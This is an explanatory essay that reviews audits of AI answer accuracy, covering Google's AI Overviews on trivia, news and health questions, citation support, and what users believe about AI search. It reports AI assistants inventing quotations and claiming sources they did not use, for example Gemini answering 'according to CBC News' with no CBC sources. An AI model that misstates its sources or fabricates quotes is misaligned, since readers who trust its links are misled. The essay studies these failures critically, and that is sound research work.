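Webb (2026) explains the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program entered each question into Google and retried several times if no overview appeared. It expanded the overview, took a screenshot, converted the image to text and downloaded the cited pages. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited text supported each claim in the overview.

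Critics questioned using one AI to grade another, since both make mistakes. For correctness, this is a smaller problem than it sounds, because GPT-5 was given the right answer and only had to check whether the overview agreed with it. Wei and colleagues reviewed 300 verdicts from an earlier grader of this kind and disagreed with two.

Long or hedged replies are harder to grade. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a Google study, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that an automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts on approximate numbers. In one case, a model put an astronomer's speed at 180 stars an hour, while the reference answer was 200. Oumi's staff checked samples of both judges' work by hand, but the one sample Webb describes contained only 25 overviews.

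The February results cover only 1,609 overviews, or 37% of the 4,326 searches described in press reports. Oumi included an overview only if every link led to a specific passage that its program could find. Webb gives no equivalent count for October, so the 85% and 91% accuracy figures may come from different sets of questions. On 158 questions that Oumi could grade in both rounds, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions, which could be due to chance. Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the rounds, so some improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

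### What the wrong answers looked like

The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, includes several of the errors. Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages Google linked to, a Facebook post did not mention the date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years.

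In other cases Google found the right page and still got the answer wrong. For a question about Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's list, which includes him, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error on a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

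A reader could have caught the last two errors by opening the link. The Marley error would have taken more work, because the linked pages did not settle the matter.

Oumi's accuracy figure covers only the answer to the question asked, not the other statements in the same overview. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, one overview gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of his death wrong. If the question asked only for his age, that overview would count as accurate. The share of overviews with at least one false statement is therefore probably higher than 9%.

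### Google's objections and the missing comparison

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". He said that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for.

The first complaint has some merit. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and the overviews were right in those cases, the true error rate would be about 6% instead of 9%. Haas and colleagues at Google found a higher share of faulty questions when they cut SimpleQA down to a cleaner set of 1,000. They removed 145 of the last 1,218 candidates (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. But they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and faulty questions are probably more common among those.

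Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the original and cleaned sets are within about three points of each other. That is weak evidence that the faults don't matter, because Haas and colleagues also made the cleaned set harder. Correcting and removing faulty questions raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100. Dropping the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6.

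Adriance is also right that SimpleQA differs from ordinary searching, but the error rate for all searches could be lower or higher than Oumi's 9%. A third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and 119 of its questions are about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Google probably does better on common questions, which many reliable pages answer. But SimpleQA doesn't cover medical advice, or anything recent, disputed or dependent on the person asking. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered that there were "no credible reports" of his death, in an overview directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. The 9% is therefore an error rate for obscure, settled facts.

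The Decoder also objects that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. Websites contain errors too, and readers misread them. Punwasi got the right answer from an ordinary result, but someone who opened only Wikipedia for the Marley question could have ended up believing either year. A fair comparison would give the same questions to two groups of people, one with overviews and one without, and score what they believed afterwards.

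One later test did include ordinary search results, although on a different subject. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It covered false stories spread by foreign governments. Chatbots exposed users to fewer falsehoods than search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots, but still disputed the false story most of the time. So an AI answer is not always a worse guide than a list of links, particularly when the list is likely to include propaganda sites.

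Retrieval clearly reduces errors. In Google's analysis, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time, about three times the rate Oumi found for AI Overviews, though the questions may not have been the same. Google has since replaced the version of Gemini that Oumi tested in February. The Decoder reports that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 in tests by Artificial Analysis. Those tests measure the model's own knowledge, and AI Overviews may use a smaller model, so the gain for someone searching is probably much less than 38 points. Some gain is still likely, and the 91% accuracy Oumi found may well understate the current accuracy of AI Overviews.

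### How many wrong answers an hour?

The *Times* wrote that Google "provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The number of wrong AI Overviews is the number of searches multiplied by the share that trigger an Overview (the activation rate) and by the error rate. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. Five trillion a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million.

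This would be the number of wrong answers only if every search produced an AI Overview. The audits of activation rates give much lower totals:

| Activation rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong AI Overviews an hour at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Every search gets an overview | 51 million |
| 67% | Aral's fixed set, mostly questions, US, 2025 | 34 million |
| 42% | The same set, US, 2024 | 22 million |
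| 18% | All searches by Pew's US panel, March 2025 | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu's trending searches, US, spring 2026 | 7 million |

*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) estimates that AI Overviews give up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. This figure corresponds to an activation rate of 50%.

Of these figures, Pew's 18% most closely reflects ordinary searching, but overviews have probably become more common since March 2025. At a 9% error rate, the total is therefore likely to be above nine million, but it would reach 20 million only if overviews appeared on about 39% of all searches.

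The error rate is the weaker part of the calculation, because it comes from obscure trivia questions and nobody has measured it for a representative sample of searches. If overviews were wrong on only 3% of ordinary searches, Pew's activation rate would still give about three million wrong answers an hour, or more than 70 million a day. Most would do no harm, because many people scroll past the overview or don't much care about the answer.

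### Correct answers that the links do not fully support

The *Times* also reported that the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's diagram shows that both figures come from the 158 questions in the matched comparison and are shares of all answers, including wrong ones. As shares of correct answers alone, they are about 42% and 60%. In the larger February sample, the share was 57%. A rise this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 158 questions.

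Oumi's standard for support is stricter than it appears in the press reports. Links in an AI Overview often lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi gave HallOumi++ only that passage, with the page's title and address. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, the claim failed. An overview failed if even one of its claims did, and the average overview had three claims. The *Times* wrote that the linked websites "did not completely support" the answers, but Oumi did not check the whole pages.

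Xu and colleagues audited trending searches and found that 11% of claims lacked proper support. Oumi's figure was 33% of 4,876 claims. They checked different amounts of text, which probably explains a good part of the gap, and Oumi's obscure questions may explain some of the rest.

The cause of the rise between October and February is also unclear. Gemini 3 may have added more detail from its training, or drawn more on parts of the page outside the linked passage. Google may also have changed how it chooses passages to link. In all three cases, people have a harder time confirming an answer by clicking on its links.

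Only 39% of the overviews in the February sample were both correct and fully supported. Webb calls these "trustworthy", though many of the others may be entirely correct but not fully supported.

### From the Tow Center's tests to the broadcasters' study

In November 2024, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT's search function 200 quotations from 20 publishers and asked where each came from. ChatGPT was partly or wholly wrong 153 times, and it said only seven times that it could not answer properly.

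In March 2025, researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They did this badly even though the researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. But few people paste a sentence into a chatbot to find out who published it, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often the tools get normal questions wrong.

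The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more typical questions. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot in May and June 2025. The questions came from the broadcasters' audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

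Journalists then judged 2,709 replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they kept opinion separate from fact, and whether they added a slant that the source did not have. On each criterion, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
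| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The assistants differed much less on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of replies. Many of these errors were out-of-date facts. Three of the assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died, and Copilot's reply also gave the date of his death. In a reply about bird flu, Copilot presented a vaccine trial in Oxford as news, based on a BBC article from 2006.

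Twelve percent of the replies that contained direct quotations had significant problems with them. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation from a union leader and apparently made up two others.

The subject of the question made a large difference. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found significant issues in 48% of replies on whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of replies on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The figure was 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup, a question closer to those in SimpleQA.

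### How far to trust the 45%

Gemini's sourcing greatly raises the overall figure. Without Gemini, about 34% of replies had a significant issue. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its replies, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were false or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked it about fires in Los Angeles, it gave the causes "according to CBC News" and listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

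The EBU suggests that the request to use a broadcaster's sources may have caused this by leading Gemini to add the broadcaster's name to its text without finding the articles. Few people word their questions this way, so Gemini's 72% probably overstates how often ordinary users would have had the problem. The figure also doesn't apply to Google Search, because the broadcasters tested the Gemini chatbot. AI Overviews and AI Mode run on Gemini models too, but they select and display links differently.

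The judges were journalists whose employers compete with AI answers for readers, and CBC and Radio-Canada are among the media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. Anyone can check the errors about the pope and the invented quotations, so this conflict of interest matters mainly for the ratings of context and slant, where a journalist may expect a three-paragraph reply to cover as much as a full article. The study also has no baseline, because the journalists did not rate ordinary search results or their own broadcasters' reports by the same standard.

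The best evidence of change over time comes from the BBC, which had run a similar test on the same four assistants in December 2024. The share of replies with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Most of that fall is probably real. It may understate the progress, because the BBC used paid versions of at least three of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, and that difference could be due to chance because each round had only a few hundred replies. Gemini accounted for most of that drop, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

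Refusals to answer also fell, from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% across all the broadcasters in 2025. Some evaluators thought this made matters worse. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the right reply was "we don't know".

### News tests in 2026

The EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. The models behind all four assistants have changed since those results, and other groups have tested newer models.

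For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues wrote 2,100 factual questions from BBC News stories and put them to six chatbots on the day the stories appeared. The test ran for two weeks in February 2026 and included two versions of Gemini 3. The questions came from six of the BBC's regional services, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports large differences in accuracy between regions. Accuracy also fell sharply when questions were imperfectly worded. People trying to find out about a story often get a detail wrong in the question, so tests with carefully written questions may make chatbots look more reliable than they are in use.

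Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% depends heavily on what the testers counted as bias or a poor source, so the 36% is more useful. It is not comparable with Oumi's 9%, because a long answer about an election contains many statements and a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong.

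Chatbots did better on a small set of questions from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. The faults were mostly outdated figures and missing qualifications. Several chatbots, for example, presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, so a reader in Scotland could be given a rule that applies only in England.

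## Health searches: the liver-test case and the medical audits

A test that compares an AI answer with a reference answer can pass a statement that is true in general but wrong for the person reading it. This happens easily with health questions, where the right answer often depends on the reader's age, sex, medicines or medical history. The best-known example is a search about liver blood tests that the *Guardian* reported in January 2026.

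### The Guardian's investigation

The Guardian ran a range of health searches on Google and showed the AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. Several reviewers found misleading or incorrect advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*.

One search was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* quotes the *Guardian*'s description of the overview as "masses of numbers, little context", with no allowance for the patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. The British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity, had noticed the problem in early 2025. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, said the figures in the overviews could differ drastically from what is considered normal. Liver disease often causes no symptoms until a late stage, so she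 feared people with serious disease would think their result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

The *Guardian* also found an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying. The cancer and its treatment often cause severe weight loss, and patients need calories to withstand chemotherapy or surgery.

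Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews are factual and helpful, and that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots. A screenshot can cut off a caveat, but many readers would have missed the same caveat if it was below the "Show more" button. Google later told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it.

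### How a correct range can mislead

Google's clinicians and the charity may both be right about the liver overview. Liver blood tests measure several enzymes and other substances whose levels change when the liver is unhealthy. For each one, a laboratory typically tests healthy people and takes the middle 95% of their results as the normal range. The range therefore depends on who those people were and on the laboratory's equipment. Men tend to have more of the enzyme ALT in their blood than women, and growing children have much more of the enzyme ALP than adults because bone also produces it.

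Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's website gives 55 units per litre as the upper limit for ALT, while a different laboratory uses 35 for women. A woman whose result from that laboratory is 48 has a raised level, and her doctor may want to repeat the test or look for a cause. If an AI Overview repeats the hospital's 55, she will conclude that she is fine. The number is correct for that hospital and the linked page supports it, so the overview would do well in an audit of claim fidelity. She cannot tell from a bare list of numbers that the range does not apply to her.

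The missing advice would take two sentences. Readers should compare their result with the range on their own laboratory report. They should keep their appointment even if the result is within that range, because normal results do not rule out liver disease.

### Why removing two queries did not fix the problem

On 11 January, the *Guardian* reported that Google had removed AI Overviews for two exact queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and "what is the ...". Both queries still had no overview two days later, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*.

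After the removal, slightly reworded queries still produced AI summaries. Android Authority gives the example of "lft reference range", which uses the common abbreviation for liver function tests. Particle.news' *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe* says that later checks found no overviews for the reworded queries. But on 29 January the British Liver Trust was still warning that a differently worded question might bring up a misleading overview. Google also went on offering AI Mode for the removed queries, so users could still get an AI answer with one click (TechBriefly, 2026).

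Removing overviews for particular liver-test queries can miss others, because people can ask about a test in hundreds of ways, including by naming a single enzyme or typing in their own result. It also doesn't change the process that wrote the answer. The error probably arose because the snippets Google's model works from can separate a table of numbers from a note elsewhere on the page about sex or laboratory. The same could happen with kidney, thyroid or hormone tests. Vanessa Hebditch, the British Liver Trust's director of communications and policy, welcomed the removals but called them "nit-picking a single search result", in remarks that iAfrica reprinted. A more lasting fix would be for every overview about test ranges to direct readers to the range on their own report.

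### Pregnancy and baby-care searches

The *Guardian*'s examples do not show how often health overviews mislead, because journalists look for searches that go wrong. The British Liver Trust cites a survey in which 49% of members of the Patient Information Forum had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI Overviews. This does not show how often overviews mislead either, because a member who had seen only one bad overview would count toward the 49%.

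Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, instead compiled 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care before looking at any answers. The questions came from a public log of Bing searches, and some were reworded. In April 2025, Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the questions. For 322 questions it also showed a featured snippet, quoted from a single web page, and human coders compared the two.

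The overview and the snippet were inconsistent in about a third of these cases. For example, they gave conflicting guidance on whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. Such direct contradictions were rare, at 1.8%, or about six pairs. Mismatched numbers were far more common, at 18.7%, but they are not always errors, since two reputable websites may give different ages for a baby's first tooth. Hu and colleagues did not judge which answer was medically right, so the one-third figure is not an error rate. Still, parents often had to choose between two prominent answers from the same company.

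Only 11% of the overviews advised the reader to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which searches need that advice, and a parent asking when babies start to smile probably doesn't need it. The results are more worrying for questions about whether something is safe, where between 13% and 21% of overviews, depending on the question's wording, explicitly said that it was important to see a professional. However, 97% of all the overviews were highly relevant to the question, and asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" did not measurably bias the answer.

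In the code of the results pages, Hu and colleagues also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Sixteen percent of these had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of visible overviews, and the hidden overviews agreed with the featured snippet much less often. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google can therefore withhold an answer after its model has written it. A check at that stage could catch a list of test ranges without context, however the user had worded the question.

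### Marking overviews against physicians' criteria

The most direct evidence on the quality of medical answers comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Physicians had written a marking scheme for each conversation. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

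The overviews earned 38.2% of all available points. They scored 54.2% on accuracy but only 21.6% on completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that a physician would expect. The omissions in the liver overview therefore look typical of health overviews, even if the search itself was unusual. When physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. This figure covers only those questions, so it is not the share of all health overviews with harmful advice.

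These scores are probably lower than overviews would get on everyday searches. Half of the questions were longer than 31 words, and some were whole conversations, which few people would paste into a search box. The overviews averaged 283 words, while the typical marking scheme had 12 criteria, so even a good short answer would miss points. Agnoli and colleagues did not mark the ordinary search results by the same criteria, so it is unclear whether a reader would have done better with the links.

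Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the marking. This is a smaller concern, because in a sample of 3,000 judgments GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with each other.

### Do the cited pages support medical answers?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, developed a way to check citations in bulk. They collected 1,200 pages from the Mayo Clinic, the physicians' reference site UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five language models answered with sources. GPT-4 then checked each statement against every source in the same answer. On 284 pairs of statement and source, its verdict matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

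Four of the models had no web access, and between 30% and 60% of the addresses they cited did not lead to a valid page. A version of GPT-4 that could search the web did not invent addresses, but its sources still did not support about 30% of its statements. The doctors had checked pairs only from models without web access, so the 88% may not apply exactly to that result.

Two audits of AI Overviews in 2026 produced figures on either side of this one.

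| Audit | System | Questions | Statements that a cited page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 with web search, early 2024 | Written from medical web pages | about 70% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Trending health searches | 94.8% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | Long health questions | 56.7% |

Agnoli and colleagues used Oumi's checking model HallOumi, which was stricter than human coders. Their 56.7% figure is corrected for this, but the correction is based on 100 statements they checked by hand. The figure also leaves out factual statements that Google didn't link to a source, which made up another 20.8% of all statements. Xu's figure is probably the better guide for a short health search, and Agnoli's for a long description of symptoms.

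In one of Agnoli's examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. Overviews with no sources were more common for questions the researchers classed as high risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). Overviews with well-supported statements did no better on the physicians' criteria, so a reader who confirms that the links support an overview learns little about whether its advice is sound.

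### What people would otherwise read

Ordinary search results also contain poor medical advice. Hu and colleagues rated the most common websites in their audit and found that shops, social media and other low-credibility sites made up 35% of the ordinary links but 17% of the sources in AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the top five results, where the ordinary pages did better on four of six quality criteria covering things like named authors, references and dates. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on institutions such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. An overview may therefore be better than the results far down the page, but not better than the first few links.

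Good medical pages are often hard to read. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) criticize AI health advice in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, but they accept that it can put technical language into plain words and reach people who cannot afford a doctor. A March 2026 poll they cite found that about a third of American adults use AI for health information. Of those users, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted information quickly, and 36% said they were more comfortable looking things up privately.

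Expert reviewers have often rated chatbots' answers highly. A systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that evaluators in many studies judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, especially on general questions, and that the studies generally found no major harmful errors. Chatbots have done badly in other tests. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes one in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The results depend heavily on which questions the testers choose and how strictly they mark the answers.

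An accurate answer from a chatbot also may not lead to a good decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot or a source of their own choice. The language models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. Yet people who used them made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

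The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbots sometimes misled them, according to Nature Asia (2026). Missing information is probably a bigger problem for AI Overviews, because a typical search is only a few words long. Someone who types "normal range for liver blood tests" has not mentioned their age, sex or laboratory, and the overview appears without a request for those details. The trial used GPT-4o and two other models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting the relevant details from users.

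### Errors and injuries

Documented injuries are much harder to find than documented errors such as the pancreatic cancer advice and the instruction to keep a child awake. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He developed bromide poisoning and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. DeVerna and colleagues also cite news coverage of a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT led to another man's near-fatal health crisis. Both cases involve a chatbot that the person chose to consult, not an AI Overview. The British Liver Trust warned that the liver overviews could delay diagnosis, but it did not describe a patient whose diagnosis had been delayed.

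A lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that AI answers are safe. Doctors record their advice in patients' files, and regulators collect reports of harm from medicines, but nothing similar exists for AI answers. DeVerna and colleagues point out that someone wrongly reassured by an AI answer may never connect it with a late diagnosis. Benefits also go unrecorded, as when someone recognises the signs of a stroke from an AI overview and calls an ambulance.

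An error can injure people only if they act on it. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, watched people search for health information and asked them to think aloud. About a third commented on AI Overviews, mostly with suspicion, and nobody reported ending their search there. This is only limited reassurance, because people may search more thoroughly when a researcher is watching.

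## What users believe is happening when they get an AI answer

The suspicion that Wardle and colleagues saw in health searchers protects people only if they direct it at the answers most likely to be wrong. To do that, they need some idea of what the system can and cannot do. Polls suggest that few people could describe how a language model works. But the best-known poll is a poor guide to how people understand AI search, because it counts "looking up" as a wrong answer, and search systems do look things up. In a close study of people using an AI search system, participants had a roughly correct picture of how it worked but still mostly trusted its links without checking them.

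### Does a chatbot look up its answers?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI and published the full data. Punya Mishra's reanalysis, *How do people think AI works* (2026), reports that 45% believed an AI responding to a prompt is "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the description Mishra counts as correct, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

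Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing next-word guessing. Practice probably doesn't help because users see only their question and a fluent answer, which looks much the same whichever description is true.

The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know". Someone choosing at random would pick next-word guessing a quarter of the time, so some of the 28% who chose it probably had no idea. Random choice can't explain why the database answer was so popular.

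A bigger problem is how to score the answers. A model produces text by predicting the next word, but by August 2025 ChatGPT and Gemini could also search the web. A respondent who had just watched ChatGPT run a search had good reason to choose the "looking up" option. For AI search, only the words "exact answer" make that option wrong, because the model writes a new text from what the search retrieves. Respondents had no option that combined retrieval with prediction.

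Each belief leads to different mistakes. People who think AI search looks up answers in a database will expect it to return the same answer to the same question and to indicate when it has no entry. It does neither reliably. People who think it only guesses will underrate it, because retrieval reduces errors. They may also overlook that a bad answer can come from a bad web page.

Mishra also reports that only 51% of the public knew that AI can make things up, including 49% of users and 52% of non-users. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each group. The wrong answers suggest that the question tested whether people knew the term "hallucination". About a fifth of respondents thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had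 overwhelmed the system. People can know that ChatGPT gets things wrong without knowing the term, so the 51% probably understates how many are aware of errors.

Researchers, too, can have trouble telling retrieval from memory. For *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025), a study for Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, the polling company YouGov interviewed 24 internet users about searches they had just done. YouGov could not be certain whether the chatbots these users described had searched the web or answered from training alone.

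### Twenty people using Copilot in Edge

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people at King's College London using Microsoft's Edge browser, which has the AI assistant Copilot in a panel beside the page. Participants first researched the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient of their choice, then planned a weekend visit to a local city, with transport, a museum and a restaurant. They had to start each task with Copilot but could move on to pages it suggested. They thought aloud as they worked, and after each task the interviewer asked them why Copilot had included the information and links it did.

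Participants most often thought of Copilot as a search engine that runs a search on the prompt and summarises the results. Seymour and colleagues call this "surprisingly close" to the truth, since Copilot bases its answers on a Bing search. But participants had help in reaching this view, because the interviewer had introduced Copilot by asking it about the day's weather, to show that it had live information. Copilot also displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it works. If those messages led participants to this view, users can learn a fair amount about retrieval from a single line on the screen.

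Participants agreed much less on how Copilot chooses what to include. They widely thought it chose by popularity, but they meant different things by this. Some meant the top Google results or the most visited pages. One thought Copilot repeated whatever most sources said about honey, and another thought it learned from earlier users' ratings of its answers.

Participants also had conflicting beliefs about how to write prompts. Some included as much detail as they could because they believed a detailed prompt gets a detailed answer. Others kept prompts short, or split a task into several prompts, because they believed the system misses details in long ones. Still others wrote as if to a person. They had learned these methods through trial and error, from friends, and on social media, where one participant had repeatedly looked for ready-made prompts. Nobody mentioned guidance from the companies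 that make the assistants.

When Copilot did not return what they wanted, participants often blamed their own prompt. They were partly right, because Suzgun and colleagues found that wording affects accuracy on news questions. But someone who blames every bad answer on their wording never learns how often the system fails on well-worded questions, so experience does little to correct their trust. Asking the same question twice would be an easy test, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. Many participants had no reason to try it, since they believed Copilot would answer the same question the same way unless its sources changed.

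Participants knew about hallucination, and many said they would check anything with real consequences. They usually checked with an ordinary web search. A search can reveal that Copilot misread a page, but if the page itself is wrong and ranks highly on both Google and Bing, the search will seem to confirm the error. A Google search may also open with an AI Overview, in which case people are checking one AI answer against another.

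Links reassured most participants even when they didn't click them, an effect that controlled experiments can measure better than interviews. One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a link, and judged it reliable because of its address and its connection with the National Health Service. The participant didn't notice until the interviewer asked what the site was about that it offered training in how to talk to people in distress, and that "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought Copilot's claim about bleeding and bruising was correct, because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts.

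The participants were more alert to advertising. They had seen sponsored results on Google and social media, and they suspected that companies might have paid for Copilot's links. This suspicion is sensible, but it does not help people notice when a link offered as a source on thyme is unrelated to the herb.

Twenty interviews can show that people hold a belief but not how common it is. The participants were all students at one university, 17 were women, and their average age was 25. Seymour and colleagues suggest that people in universities may trust links more than others do, because they are used to academic papers with accurate references. The sessions probably took place around early 2024, since participants mentioned both Bard and Gemini, the name that replaced it that February. Copilot used GPT-4 at the time. If newer models choose better links, trusting those links is more reasonable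 now than it was for these students.

### Who knows that they are reading an AI answer?

People can apply what they know about AI errors only if they recognise an AI answer. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results. Sixty percent said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. Among adults under 30, 72% said they read the summaries, while among those 65 and over, 38% did and 14% were unsure (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026).

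In the same survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, so at least 11% of American adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Of those who don't use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of the technology's accuracy as a major reason. Some of them may be reading AI answers on Google anyway. *What do Americans think AI is* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that although 96% of adults had heard of AI, only 3% named search engines as the first type of AI that came to mind, compared with 29% who named chatbots.

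The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* suggests similar uncertainty elsewhere. The institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries in June and July 2025. On average, 54% said they had seen an AI answer to one of their searches in the past week, and 19% didn't know whether they had.

In France, 29% said they had seen an AI answer, although Google had not launched AI Overviews there. Some of them will have used another search engine with AI answers, but others may have mistaken a featured snippet for one. People can also read an AI answer without recognizing it, so some of those who told Pew that they never read AI summaries probably do.

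### Why trust figures range from 28% to 53%

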